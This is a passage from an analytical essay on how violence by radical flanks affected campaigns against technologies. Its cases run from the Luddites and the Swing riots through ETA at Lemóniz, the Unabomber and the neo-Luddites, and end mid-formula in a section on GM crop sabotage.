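Some employers gave way to the Luddites. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that most Nottingham hosiers had agreed to better rates by early 1812 and that wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. Another historian, Eric Hobsbawm, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". A hosier with a few dozen frames in scattered cottages could not guard them, so he was better off conceding.

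The government, which had an army, chose to suppress the unrest rather than make concessions. It sent some 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, and in March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime over Lord Byron's objections in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

Gravener Henson, a Nottingham framework-knitter, tried to address the same grievances through legislation. In February 1812 he and other knitters formed a committee that collected subscriptions, petitioned Parliament and lobbied its members for a bill against fraudulent goods and abuses in the payment of wages. The House of Commons passed a weakened version in July, and the House of Lords rejected it within days.

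The case for blaming the Luddites for this defeat is weak. Opponents in Parliament objected on economic principle to the state interfering between masters and workers, and Parliament had been acting on that principle for years. Woollen workers had petitioned it to enforce old laws against finishing machinery, but in 1809, two years before the first Luddite attacks, it repealed those laws. In 1813 and 1814 it also abolished the Elizabethan rules on wages and apprenticeship. Henson's bill would probably have failed even if Nottinghamshire had been peaceful. The disorder may have won the bill a quicker hearing, since the Commons had little other reason to spend that summer on the stocking trade.

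The harm to Henson himself is easier to establish. He had argued for lawful methods, yet some officials suspected him of directing the Luddites. In 1817, when he went to London to plead for the lives of condemned men, the government arrested him and held him for months without trial. This was possible because Parliament had suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review an imprisonment. In Gupta's terms, he had separated himself from the radicals, but strong authorities still refused him.

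### Captain Swing and the election of 1831

The Swing riots had a larger political result, though not one the rioters had asked for. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England. Landless farm labourers broke the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work of beating grain by hand. They also burned haystacks and farm buildings and extorted money and food from farmers, landowners and clergymen, many of whom received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

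During the riots, which ended in the spring of 1831, a Whig government led by Earl Grey took office and proposed to change how England elected its Parliament. Under the existing rules, which were almost two centuries old, at most 3 percent of the population could vote, large industrial cities had no members, and landowners in effect chose the members for many decayed small towns. The reform bill passed the Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey wanted a safer majority, and the general election that followed was effectively a referendum on reform. The Whigs and their Radical allies increased their average share of seats in English constituencies from 42.9 to 56.6 percent.

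Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots contributed to that swing. They mapped 2,818 incidents and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the constituencies' results in 1831, adjusting for each one's vote in 1826, its members' votes on an earlier reform proposal, its economy, its population and the power of local patrons. For each additional riot, the reformers' share of seats was about 0.47 percentage points higher. This implies a gap of 5.2 points between constituencies in the quarter with the most riots (at least 12) and those in the quarter with the fewest (one or none).

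By that estimate, the average constituency, with nine or ten riots nearby, moved by about 4.5 points. This is a third of the actual rise of 13.7 points, although Aidt and Franck describe the riots as explaining about half of it. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect, so voters seem to have responded to trouble they could see for themselves. The riots were also not correlated with the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them happened. If rioters had simply been more active in places that already leaned towards reform, there should have been a correlation.

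Riots and votes could still share some hidden local cause, so Aidt and Franck looked for a reason why one place had more riots than another that had nothing to do with its politics. The unrest had started in the Kentish village of Sevenoaks and travelled along the main roads, as labourers saw or heard what others had done. They therefore used each constituency's distance from Sevenoaks, in days of walking at 30 kilometres a day, as an "instrument", a stand-in for the part of the rioting that came from geography alone. Each extra day's walk meant about 1.03 fewer riots near a constituency and a reformers' share 2.60 points lower. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a single riot:

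2.60 / 1.03 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

This is five times the simpler estimate. Between the most and least riotous quarters of constituencies, it implies a gap of about 28 points.

The calculation is valid only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote solely through the riots. This is a demanding assumption, since Sevenoaks is close to London and the south-east grew more cereals than the north. Aidt and Franck adjusted for the type of farming and for links to London and other towns, and again found no relationship between distance and the 1830 result. But when they also adjusted for latitude and longitude, distance predicted the number of nearby riots too weakly for the usual calculation to be reliable. They still found an effect using a test designed for this problem.

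Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalyses the study and attributes the gap between the two estimates to its statistical assumptions. Aidt and Franck assumed that each additional riot had the same effect everywhere. If the effect varied with the number of riots and from place to place, the larger figure does not describe a typical constituency. Saiegh also argues that the historical evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the reform nor the claim that fear of revolution drove people to vote Whig. The estimate of about five points is more cautious, though it may still partly reflect unmeasured local conditions.

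If the riots did help reform, they helped people who wanted little to do with the rioters. The Whigs had favoured limited reform long before 1830, and they put down the riots by force, with the tacit support of their Tory opponents. As aristocrats, they were unlikely to be confused with machine-breakers, so they already had the separation from radicals that Gupta's moderates have to work for. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote from about 2 or 3 percent of the population to between 4 and 6 percent, but it did not enfranchise farm labourers or address threshing machines. Courts sentenced hundreds of rioters to transportation to Australia, the authorities hanged 19, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a harsher poor law.

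The labourers may have won more from their employers. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that threshing machines did not return on their former scale for years because farmers were afraid to use them. As in Nottinghamshire, the owners of machines vulnerable to attack gave way. But nobody had led a lawful campaign to regulate threshing machines, so there was no movement that could turn the farmers' fear into a rule.

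The theory that Aidt and Franck set out to test, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers one reason why an elite under threat might give away votes instead of better wages. Unrest is temporary, and everyone knows that a government can cancel a promise of higher wages or fewer machines once the crowds have gone home. The right to vote is much harder to take back. The theory fits the middle-class reformers better than the labourers, who received neither votes nor better wages. It implies that a promise made under threat in a dispute over technology, such as a temporary ban on a machine, is worth little unless it leaves behind something durable, like a regulator with its own powers or a plant that nobody can afford to restart.

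### The Lemóniz nuclear plant

In 1972 the electricity company Iberduero planned several nuclear power stations on and near the Basque coast of northern Spain. Opponents stopped one of them, at Deba, without violence. *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (Serra Riera, 2026) describes how a local commission collected signatures and gave talks about the risks, the town council declared its opposition, and the sculptor Eduardo Chillida designed a sticker, of which 200,000 copies were distributed. The provincial government commissioned a technical report and, based on its findings, opposed the plant in 1976, and Iberduero withdrew.

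Iberduero was already building another plant at Lemóniz, which campaigners said was about 12 kilometres from Bilbao. In May 1976 residents' and parents' associations formed the Commission for the Defence of a Non-Nuclear Basque Coast to stop it by legal means. One member, José Allende, said the group opposed only these plants in such a small and crowded territory, not nuclear energy in general. At least 50,000 people and 41 associations backed the commission's complaint about irregularities in the permits. In July 1977 it called a march through Bilbao that drew between 150,000 and 200,000 people. The dispute over the plant came to be about who should govern the Basque Country as well as about safety, and some of the marchers chanted in support of ETA, the armed group fighting for Basque independence.

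ETA joined the campaign against the plant in late 1977, when the lawful movement was at or near its greatest strength. Bombs at the site killed three workers in 1978 and 1979. On 29 January 1981 ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, and threatened to kill him unless Iberduero began to demolish the plant within a week. According to the encyclopedia of Eusko Ikaskuntza, the Basque studies society, a large demonstration in Bilbao on 6 February called for his release, and his body was found that night. A general strike followed, the first called against ETA. According to *29 January 1981*, a historical piece in the Basque magazine Argia, the demonstrations were the largest yet against ETA, and the killing caused great controversy within the anti-nuclear movement.

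Public opinion and the fate of the plant then moved in opposite directions. Iberduero suspended work and waited for the Basque authorities to decide, and many employees stayed away because of threats. On 5 May 1982, about a week after they returned, ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, the project's director, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that month. The plant had cost $1.5 billion and was nearly finished, but it never opened. In 1984 a new Socialist government in Madrid included it in a national moratorium on nuclear construction.

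The moratorium makes it harder to say how much ETA achieved, because it also stopped reactors at Valdecaballeros and Trillo, in other parts of Spain, where ETA had not killed anyone. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected, the utilities were deep in debt, and the Socialists had promised to cut back the nuclear programme. Some of the Lemóniz project might therefore have failed without any attacks. But Spain completed other reactors that were already far advanced, including one at Cofrentes that began producing electricity in 1984. The first reactor at Lemóniz would probably have started too if people had been willing to work there. ETA's violence very likely prevented it from starting, which makes Lemóniz one of the clearest cases of killings stopping a technology.

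The result was much less favourable for the peaceful movement. López Romo (2025), in *El abrazo del oso* ("The Bear Hug"), argues that ETA's apparent support suffocated the anti-nuclear movement. The campaign had brought together people with different politics, including some who considered Basque independence a minor issue. ETA and two related armed groups killed 11 people in 1977, 66 in 1978, 80 in 1979 and 96 in 1980. Killings on that scale forced every organisation that opposed the plant to take a position on ETA. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College, some in the movement became more radical in support of ETA and others rejected the violence.

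Serra Riera gives a less bleak account of what came later. The conservationists, nationalists and independent leftists who had opposed Lemóniz went on to shape Basque environmentalism during the 1980s. The two accounts are compatible, because people and ideas survived the campaign even though the broad lawful coalition of 1976 and 1977 lost control of its cause. Some of its members got the outcome they had marched for, but not through their legal complaints or the public consultation that marchers had called for. López Romo relied on newspapers, internal documents and interviews with 16 prominent activists. These are good sources on how a movement changed from within, but less useful for learning what other Basques thought of it.

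The case also gives some idea of the harm that appearing to reward violence can do. López Romo found that activists who joined ETA after 1978 were often convinced that violence had already won concessions, such as the 1977 amnesty for political prisoners, and would win more. One former member later told interviewers that organisation and social agitation had stopped Lemóniz, at a time when ETA was carrying out many armed actions. An internal ETA report from December 1977 suggests that the prospect of moderate success also encouraged the violence. Its writers saw that protests were declining and reformist parties were gaining ground, feared that Spain's political reforms would take root in the Basque Country, and decided to act to prevent this. In 1978 ETA killed almost as many people as it had in the previous decade.

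Lemóniz does not fit Gupta's table neatly, because some of the plant's opponents distanced themselves from ETA while others stayed close to it. The strength of the flank may explain more. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups including Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that weak flanks make the centre of a movement look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and provoke a backlash. ETA was far stronger than any group the anti-nuclear campaigners could organise, and it could stop the plant without them.

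### Campaigns against regimes and campaigns about technology

Three cases cannot show how often violence helps, and historians remember dramatic disputes. The best check on these cases is by Chenoweth and Schock, who compared 106 campaigns and found no general effect of armed flanks on success. The source of the violence may matter, though. Of the 29 campaigns in which an armed wing grew out of the nonviolent movement itself, 12 succeeded (41 percent). Where a separate armed group was active in the same country, 10 of 19 succeeded (53 percent), against 60 percent where there was none. A government can more easily blame a movement for its own armed wing than for a separate group. But the difference disappeared when they adjusted for other factors, and with so few cases it could be due to chance.

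Chenoweth and Schock found effects in both directions in their case studies. In Burma in 1988, armed groups gave the regime an excuse for repression and helped discredit its opponents. In South Africa in the 1980s, the armed struggle may have helped the anti-apartheid movement a little. They attribute the movement's continued foreign support partly to the restraint of the African National Congress, which mostly attacked installations and spared white civilians. ETA, by contrast, killed Ryan after his wife and children had appealed for his life on television.

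Later research finds little benefit from violence. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) links radical flanks to more repression and lower turnout, though not necessarily to less progress. Chenoweth's review of the field, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), concludes that organised armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous. The contrast between ETA's effect on its allies and the possible effect of the Swing riots on electoral reform is consistent with this distinction.

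All 106 campaigns were struggles over who should govern, and a dispute over a machine differs from them in two ways that affect the sum of costs. C is enormous for a dictator, who may lose everything by conceding, but much smaller for a democratic minister, who loses some money and some reputation by cancelling a power station. Campaigns against regimes also depend on huge numbers of people, whose strikes and refusals to cooperate a government cannot survive. A technology may depend on a few specialists and one nervous investor, whom a handful of violent people can frighten away without any popular support. For both reasons, it should be easier to stop a project through violence than to topple a regime.

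Moderates who want a technology regulated also tend to need officials who will keep listening to them for years while the rules are written and enforced, which violence cannot supply. A campaign against a dictator, by contrast, can count his departure as success even if its leaders get no office. Technology disputes most resemble struggles over a regime when the technology has become part of such a struggle, as at Lemóniz, and least when officials are still deciding how to regulate it, as European governments were with genetically modified crops.

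The freedom those officials have may matter as much as their strength. *The Radical Flank Revisited* examined opposition to American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. A radical flank tended to hurt the company where regulators had wide discretion and help it where the rules left them little choice. The study deals with stakeholders' opposition, not armed campaigns, but it suggests one reason why Deba and Lemóniz ended so differently. At Deba the provincial government had not yet committed itself and could use a technical report as grounds to refuse. By the time ETA kidnapped Ryan, Iberduero had almost finished the Lemóniz plant, and officials could no longer settle the matter by refusing approval.

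## The Unabomber and the standing of technology critics

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, sent or planted bombs between 1978 and 1995 that killed three people and injured 23. The FBI called the case UNABOM after his early targets, universities and airlines. Unlike ETA, which made it dangerous to build a power station, Kaczynski stopped no project and changed no law. He used the threat of more killings to get an argument against industrial technology published. Peaceful writers who had made parts of the same argument for decades now shared it with a murderer.

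Few readers check an argument from the beginning, and many take the author's conduct as a hint about where the ideas lead, even though an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. If a man who thinks industrial society is a disaster sends bombs, readers may suspect that other people who think so are dangerous too. This is assimilation through a shared belief, which can happen without a shared organisation.

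Disliking technology is weak evidence that someone is a bomber, because almost nobody who dislikes technology is one. *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society* (Fulano, 1996), an essay that David Watson wrote under a pseudonym for the Detroit anti-technology paper Fifth Estate, reports that the FBI's hotline received at least 20,000 tips before the arrest, though there was only one culprit. Watson's co-workers teased him about being the Unabomber because he was open about his Luddite views, and he never learned whether any of them meant it.

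### The manifesto and its sources

In 1995 Kaczynski sent a 35,000-word text, "Industrial Society and Its Future", to The New York Times and The Washington Post and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. As Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the FBI recommended publication, hoping it would help identify the author. The papers published the text jointly that September. Members of Kaczynski's family recognised his style of argument, and FBI agents arrested him in April 1996.

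Kaczynski's argument starts from the claim that people evolved to work hard for things they needed, such as food and shelter, and to succeed reasonably often, which he called the "power process". He argued that industry has made survival easy in rich countries, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, research and activism, which he thought too artificial to satisfy them. He also argued that large organisations need people to suppress anger, favouritism and other natural impulses, and that those who have absorbed the rules most deeply suffer from "oversocialization". He blamed these conditions for depression, anxiety and many other problems. Because he saw modern technology as one connected system, he believed that nobody could keep the good parts and remove the bad, and he concluded that revolutionaries must destroy all of it. A reformer could accept much of the diagnosis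 but not that conclusion, which rules out regulation in principle.

The political theorist Sean Fleming traced these ideas to their sources in a 2021 article and returned to them in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), which draws on Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters. Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Christian. Ellul argued that the search for the most efficient method in every field, which he called "technique", had come to dominate modern life and that nobody was really in control of it. Kaczynski took the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and apparently took oversocialization from the biologist René Dubos.

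Kaczynski's brother David described Ellul's *The Technological Society* as Ted's "bible", according to a post on The Society Pages, a sociology site. The post's author, who admires Ellul, thinks Kaczynski misused the book egregiously. Ellul died in 1994, before the manifesto was published. Most of the critics who were called to account for the manifesto in 1995 were living Americans whose books resembled it but, as far as Kaczynski's papers show, had contributed little or nothing to it.

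### Neo-Luddites in the newspapers

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in the magazine Utne Reader. Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, a pamphlet on the movement, describes the manifesto as an attempt to give legitimacy to people troubled by modern technology. The adapted text in *technology is political* (Glendinning, 2012) says that neo-Luddites do not oppose technology as such. They wanted tools that users could understand and help create, and community-controlled energy from sun, wind and water.

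Glendinning also favoured dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, as well as genetic engineering and television, and argued that regulating individual products was not enough. Her examples of resistance included Indian villagers who protected trees with their bodies and a woman who smashed a computer at an American air base. She used lawful means, but her aims went far beyond those of most people who want a technology regulated. When the Unabomber's text appeared five years later, readers who compared the two could find real similarities.

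Kirkpatrick Sale, who had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, was the neo-Luddites' best-known voice. In January 1995 he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage. The FBI asked him to read the bomber's manuscript, and his review in The Nation reached newsstands just as the newspapers printed the text. Sale had argued that publication would probably prevent more deaths. He found the writing wooden and the argument poor. In the extract that the magazine reprinted as *April 3, 1996* (Sale, 2015), he wrote that he could not work out what kind of revolution the author wanted. But he also wrote that he and the bomber shared "a great many views", and he called the central point, that industrialism had been a disaster for humanity, "absolutely crucial".

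Sale's opponents immediately used this candour against him. In *Unabomber*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 25 September, Postrel (1995) called the bomber's movement "the violent arm of Sale's movement of resistance". She conceded that agreeing with a terrorist's philosophy is not endorsing terrorism, but she thought this philosophy was itself monstrous because it was hostile to the pursuit of knowledge. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, said the manifesto sounded a lot like Sale. A commentary published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, described the bombings as the "logical end result" of the environmental movement.

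Sympathisers made the same comparison for the opposite reason. In *The Luddites are Back*, Bauerlein (1996) observed that some of the bomber's points could have come from Sale's books, or from those of ten other writers, including Wendell Berry, Neil Postman and Bill McKibben. She meant that the bomber was not alone in having second thoughts about industrial technology, but a hostile reader could have used her list to cast suspicion on the writers it included.

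The manifesto brought the neo-Luddites publicity. An unauthorised edition made the best-seller lists, and the investor Esther Dyson called its author a maniac but said he was "asking valid questions". But Bauerlein thought the headline writers had barely touched on the wider unease about technology before moving on, so many readers may never have heard of any peaceful critics to contrast with the bomber. Fulano thought the bombings had mostly titillated people and given officials another pretext to harass and watch activists. The essay gives no figures for either effect.

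The Second Luddite Congress met at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in mid-April 1996, less than two weeks after the Unabomber's arrest. Its organiser, Scott Savage, edited a magazine called Plain and had begun planning a "nonresistant Luddism" before anyone knew the bomber's name. E Magazine's *Plain and Simple* reports little sympathy for the Unabomber, who had given technophobes "a bad name", but some support for his basic message. The delegates rejected the violence of the original Luddites. They were less sure about sabotage, and one asked whether nonviolence could include vandalising the machines cutting down the last virgin forest.

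The bomber may not have been the delegates' main problem, though. After a day at the congress, Glenn (1996) concluded in *Beardless in Barnesville* that fear of hypocrisy was the only thing they all had in common. They had accepted the view that people must give up electricity before they may worry about technology, and according to Glenn, mainstream coverage of the congress reflected the same view. Attendees suggested questioning manufacturers about working conditions before buying anything, and replacing traffic lights with stop signs. The final "Statement of Means" affirmed rest, solitude and "fasting from production and consumption". Savage and his colleagues planned no third congress. A movement with this programme would have struggled to influence a legislature even without the bombings.

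### Earth First! and the label "ecoterrorist"

Earth First!, a radical environmental group that sabotaged logging operations, was in a weaker position than Sale because Kaczynski had read its journal. After Kaczynski's arrest, ABC News reported that he had attended an Earth First! presentation in Montana in 1994. The news agency IPS reported that the presentation took place at a conference held by a different group, the Native Forest Network, and that activists said ABC had relied on old accusations by a man who had worked for the timber industry. The Earth First! Journal (1996) printed a rebuttal in May.

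Partisan politics encouraged the comparison. After an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, many on the American left blamed the Republican Party and the National Rifle Association. Fleming argues that conservative commentators retaliated that September by blaming environmentalists for the Unabomber. The television host Tony Snow thought the manifesto sounded like Vice President Al Gore's book *Earth in the Balance*. *Unabomber And Earth First* (Berkes, 1996), a report for the American public radio network NPR, likewise compared the scrutiny of environmentalists' language with the earlier scrutiny of right-wing militias.

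Critics kept linking radical environmentalists to the Unabomber after the news coverage faded. In June 1997 opponents of environmental regulation launched a book at the Capitol in Washington. In its *News Conference on Eco-Terrorist Violence* (1997), the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise promised details of more than a thousand crimes committed "to save nature", and the book's subtitle ended with the words "The World of the Unabomber". Critics also used Kaczynski's conviction in January 1998 as what *Religion violence and radical environmentalism* (Taylor, 1998) calls "exhibit one". But Taylor points out that they had been calling radical environmentalists terrorists long before anybody knew of the bomber's sympathies. Earth First! would have faced the charge without Kaczynski, although he gave its accusers a far better example.

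Fleming examined whether the term "ecoterrorist" fits Kaczynski. The question matters to scholars because, if he was not an environmentalist, the record contains hardly any killings for the environment. One study of 11,562 illegal incidents connected with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found only four fatal attacks. Kaczynski carried out three of them. In the fourth, an animal rights activist murdered the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn and said he had done it to protect Muslims.

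Fleming compared the structure of Kaczynski's ideas with that of environmentalist ideologies and examined where he got them. The evidence mostly counted against classing him as an environmentalist. Kaczynski first heard of Earth First! in about 1987, some nine years into his bombing campaign, when his views were already well developed. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as a balance among living things and to hold life sacred, whereas he saw a violent struggle for survival that made human violence natural. He conceded that rational planning might one day solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the technological system because such planning was incompatible with freedom as he understood it. Fleming therefore prefers to call him an "anti-tech terrorist".

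The evidence favours Fleming's label over the older one, because it explains why Kaczynski attacked computer scientists and geneticists, and why he wanted Earth First! to devote half its journal to the industrial-technological system. The older label still has some support. Kaczynski sincerely cared about "wild nature", a concept he took from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. He wrote to The Wilderness Society in 1969 about the over-management of wild land, and he used radical environmental publications to choose some of his victims. Fleming accepts all of this, and warns against defending environmentalism's peaceful record by declaring that anyone who kills is not a true environmentalist.

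The correction is less welcome to technology critics than to environmentalists. If Kaczynski was an anti-technology terrorist, then the peaceful people whose views are closest to his are those who oppose particular technologies. Sale and Earth First! also could not have cited this evidence when they needed it, because the University of Michigan opened its Kaczynski papers in 2000 and the other archive Fleming used became available only in 2021.

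Linking respectable people to Kaczynski could also backfire. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put his face on a billboard near Chicago with a slogan implying that people who believed in global warming were like him. The Society Pages recounts that the campaign soon looked like a miscalculation and that the institute withdrew it. Several corporate donors, including the insurer State Farm, stopped supporting the institute. By then millions of people accepted that the climate was warming, and they knew from their own acquaintances that this belief did not make people violent. Few Americans in 1995 had similar firsthand knowledge of neo-Luddites.

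### Why Bill Joy got a hearing

In April 2000 Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Near the beginning he quoted a long passage by Kaczynski about what might follow if machines learned to do everything better than people. Kaczynski wrote that humanity might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or that a small elite might control the machines and no longer need everyone else.

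Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named the passage's author only on the following page. He told the readers of Wired that he began handing the book to friends, letting them read the quotation and watching their reaction when they discovered who had written it. His friends therefore judged the argument before they knew its source, whereas most people in 1995 had known about the murders before they read the manifesto, if they read it at all. Joy's test was informal, with no record of the answers and no comparison group. A proper version would give the same passage to two random groups, tell only one of them who wrote it, and ask both how persuasive it was.

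Joy's position as chief scientist of Sun probably protected him more than the order of reading did, since nobody could take him for a man who hated computers. He also called the bombings murderous and wrote that one of them had gravely injured a friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and that he himself could easily have been the next target. The remedy he proposed, voluntary restraint by scientists, had nothing in common with the bomber's. Sale had condemned the killings too, but he smashed computers on stage and agreed with the bomber that reform was insufficient.

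The essay was widely discussed on its merits. *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000), published in a New Jersey newspaper, described it as a controversial challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Brill's Content, a magazine about the media, put Joy on its list of influential people because of the essay. Kurzweil's reply that October, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), treated the development of these technologies as inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Two prominent technologists were arguing in public about whether to abandon certain research or supervise it, and the association with Kaczynski had not prevented the debate. Joy did not get the policy he wanted, however. In 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years, while requiring some study of its social and ethical effects.

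Some readers criticized Joy for quoting Kaczynski. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, was "badly disappointed" by the article and complained that Joy had relied on Kaczynski to express his concerns. Woudhuysen, in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, objected to the "friendly reference to the Unabomber", but conceded that many people had agreed with Joy and that similar warnings later became mainstream. These objections concern Joy's use of Kaczynski more than the scenario he described.

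Moen considers another objection, which is harder to dismiss, that scholars and journalists who discuss a killer's ideas may make killing an effective way to spread ideas. Kaczynski's text reached a mass audience because he had murdered people, and the next person with a manifesto could learn from that. The counterargument is that a rule against discussing anything a murderer has written would let murderers put arguments off limits for everyone else. Joy could have avoided most of the problem by relying instead on the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he was also reading, and who wrote about machines overtaking people and had hurt nobody. When a peaceful author has made the same point, a writer loses little by quoting that author and avoids rewarding violence.

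### The bombings or the boom

The simplest version of the claim that the Unabomber set technology criticism back is E Magazine's remark that he had single-handedly given technophobes a bad name. But technology criticism may instead have lost ground because people who were getting email, new jobs and rising pensions from computers had little reason to listen to someone who wanted to dismantle them. Pew Research Center surveys found that 14 percent of American adults used the internet in 1995 and about half in 2000. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose almost fivefold between the publication of the manifesto and March 2000.

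Both explanations predict that neo-Luddism would fade in the late 1990s, so its decline doesn't show which is right. They differ over which critics should have lost standing. If the bombings caused the decline, writers who condemned the whole industrial system should have lost the most, because they sounded most like Kaczynski, and critics of a single technology should have lost little. If the boom was the cause, criticism of computers should have weakened most, whatever its tone, while opponents of unpopular technologies carried on as before.

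The known cases fit a mixture of the two explanations. Joy's warning found its audience within weeks of the stock market's peak, so neither the boom nor the memory of the bombings had made the subject impossible to raise. European campaigns against genetically modified crops grew rapidly in the same years. Both facts suggest that criticising technology was not generally taboo, and that any damage fell on the people closest to Kaczynski's conclusions. But those people were also few and divided. Glenn watched activists in Barnesville mock do-it-yourselfers and city dwellers scoff at farmers. They might have made no more progress in a decade even without the bombings or the boom.

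There appears to be no count of press coverage, book reviews or membership that would settle the matter. The surviving figures, such as the hotline tips and the best-seller lists, measure interest in Kaczynski. A researcher could start with the writers on Bauerlein's list, count the reviews and interviews each received in the five years before and after September 1995, and compare them with critics of something no terrorist had taken up, such as advertising. The results would be hard to interpret, because news of a bomber can bring a critic more coverage while making that coverage more hostile. On present evidence, the boom explains the public's indifference to neo-Luddism better than the bombings do. The bombings do explain the suspicion of Sale and critics like him, but nobody has shown that it lasted.

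### Bombs for nanotechnologists in Mexico

Joy had feared that nanotechnology could lead to accidents and weapons. Eleven years later, in April 2011, a Mexican group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "Individualists Tending towards the Wild") began sending bombs to scientists, including some who worked on nanotechnology. Fleming, quoted in the online magazine UnHerd, describes ITS as having picked up where Kaczynski left off. That August a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology outside Mexico City, and ITS claimed responsibility in a text denouncing nanotechnology. The group and its offshoots later claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece.

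The ETC Group, a lawful research and campaigning organisation with an office in Mexico City, had been calling for a moratorium on parts of nanotechnology since the early 2000s. After the August bombing, some people accused it of inspiring ITS. Silvia Ribeiro, its director for Latin America, told the journal Nature the following year that the attacks were helping nanotechnology, because they reduced the debate to a choice between the technology and the bomb.

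The accusation against ETC was less plausible than it may have looked. ETC had published its warnings for years before ITS existed, and it wanted governments to assess the risks of new materials and regulate them, whereas ITS wanted industrial civilisation to end. ITS also had a more obvious model in Kaczynski. A bomber may still take a fact or a fear from a campaigner's report, as Kaczynski took names from environmental papers, but that is a much weaker connection than inspiration. Ribeiro's fear of a polarised debate is reasonable, but her organisation had an interest in raising it, and confirming it would require evidence that Mexican officials, funders or newspapers treated ETC differently afterwards.

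### Lubrano's line between extremists and critics

Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of terrorism, offers a more systematic way to distinguish violent extremists from other critics of technology. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) finds that people who resisted technology have repeatedly feared for their livelihoods, for their connection to nature and each other, and for the survival of humanity. Violent extremism has grown out of the fear for humanity's survival. Its adherents, Lubrano writes, "have given up on attempts to regulate or reform technology" and want to bring down techno-industrial society by force.

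Lubrano treats violent anti-technology activism as a current that runs through groups otherwise hostile to one another, including insurrectionary anarchists, eco-fascists and "eco-extremists", who attack people indiscriminately in the name of nature. All of them see technology as a single all-embracing "megamachine", want to preserve what is natural and human, expect an apocalypse, and favour leaderless attacks that would hasten civilisation's collapse. Kaczynski's writings influence all of these groups.

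Glendinning's manifesto is a useful test of this scheme. In it, Glendinning treats technologies as expressions of one destructive worldview, seeks to protect communities and wild places, and speaks of gazing at "the full catastrophe of our century". The manifesto comes close to three of the four elements, but Glendinning proposed dismantling machines and building solar ones, and nothing more violent than that. The beliefs on Lubrano's list therefore identify an extremist only when combined with a commitment to violence. Giving up on reform is not enough either, since Sale had largely done so and hurt nobody.

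Lubrano does not want officials to treat the wider anxiety about technology as a security threat. The extremists are still a fringe, and ordinary policing and intelligence work should be able to contain them, whereas an exaggerated response could confirm what they say about the system. Lubrano also recommends regulating exploitative uses of technology, which is close to what moderates ask for. Others distinguish less carefully between extremists and other critics. An endorsement on the publisher's page for Lubrano's *Stop the Machines*, the book behind the article, says that anti-technology extremism "includes figures as diverse as the Unabomber and those contemporary activists who oppose AI". Most of those activists are asking for laws, and Lubrano's own definition of extremism excludes people who still hope to regulate a technology.

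## Destroyed GM crop trials and the politics of regulation

Activists in Britain and France began pulling up genetically modified (GM) crops in 1996 and 1997, while European governments were still deciding how to regulate them. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example so that they survive a particular weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. The activists mainly targeted field trials, in which companies and public institutes test these plants outdoors before farmers can grow them commercially.

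Nearly all of the attacks were sabotage, but there were also threats. Kuntz (2014), a plant scientist and firm opponent of the sabotage, reports in *The GMO case in France* that the professor who coordinated a favourable study for the French Academy of Sciences received a death threat. The moderates and the saboteurs were harder to tell apart than in the Unabomber's case. Greenpeace lobbied ministers and cut down a field of maize, and a French farmers' union worked on amendments to a bill while its members were standing trial.

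### How sabotage raises the cost of a trial

A field trial produces much of its data at the end of the season. If somebody tramples the plants in July, the researchers lose a year's work, and with vines or poplars they may lose several. Let c be the cost of running a trial, g the cost of guarding it and p the chance that somebody destroys it. The average cost of each completed trial is then

(c + g) / (1 − p)

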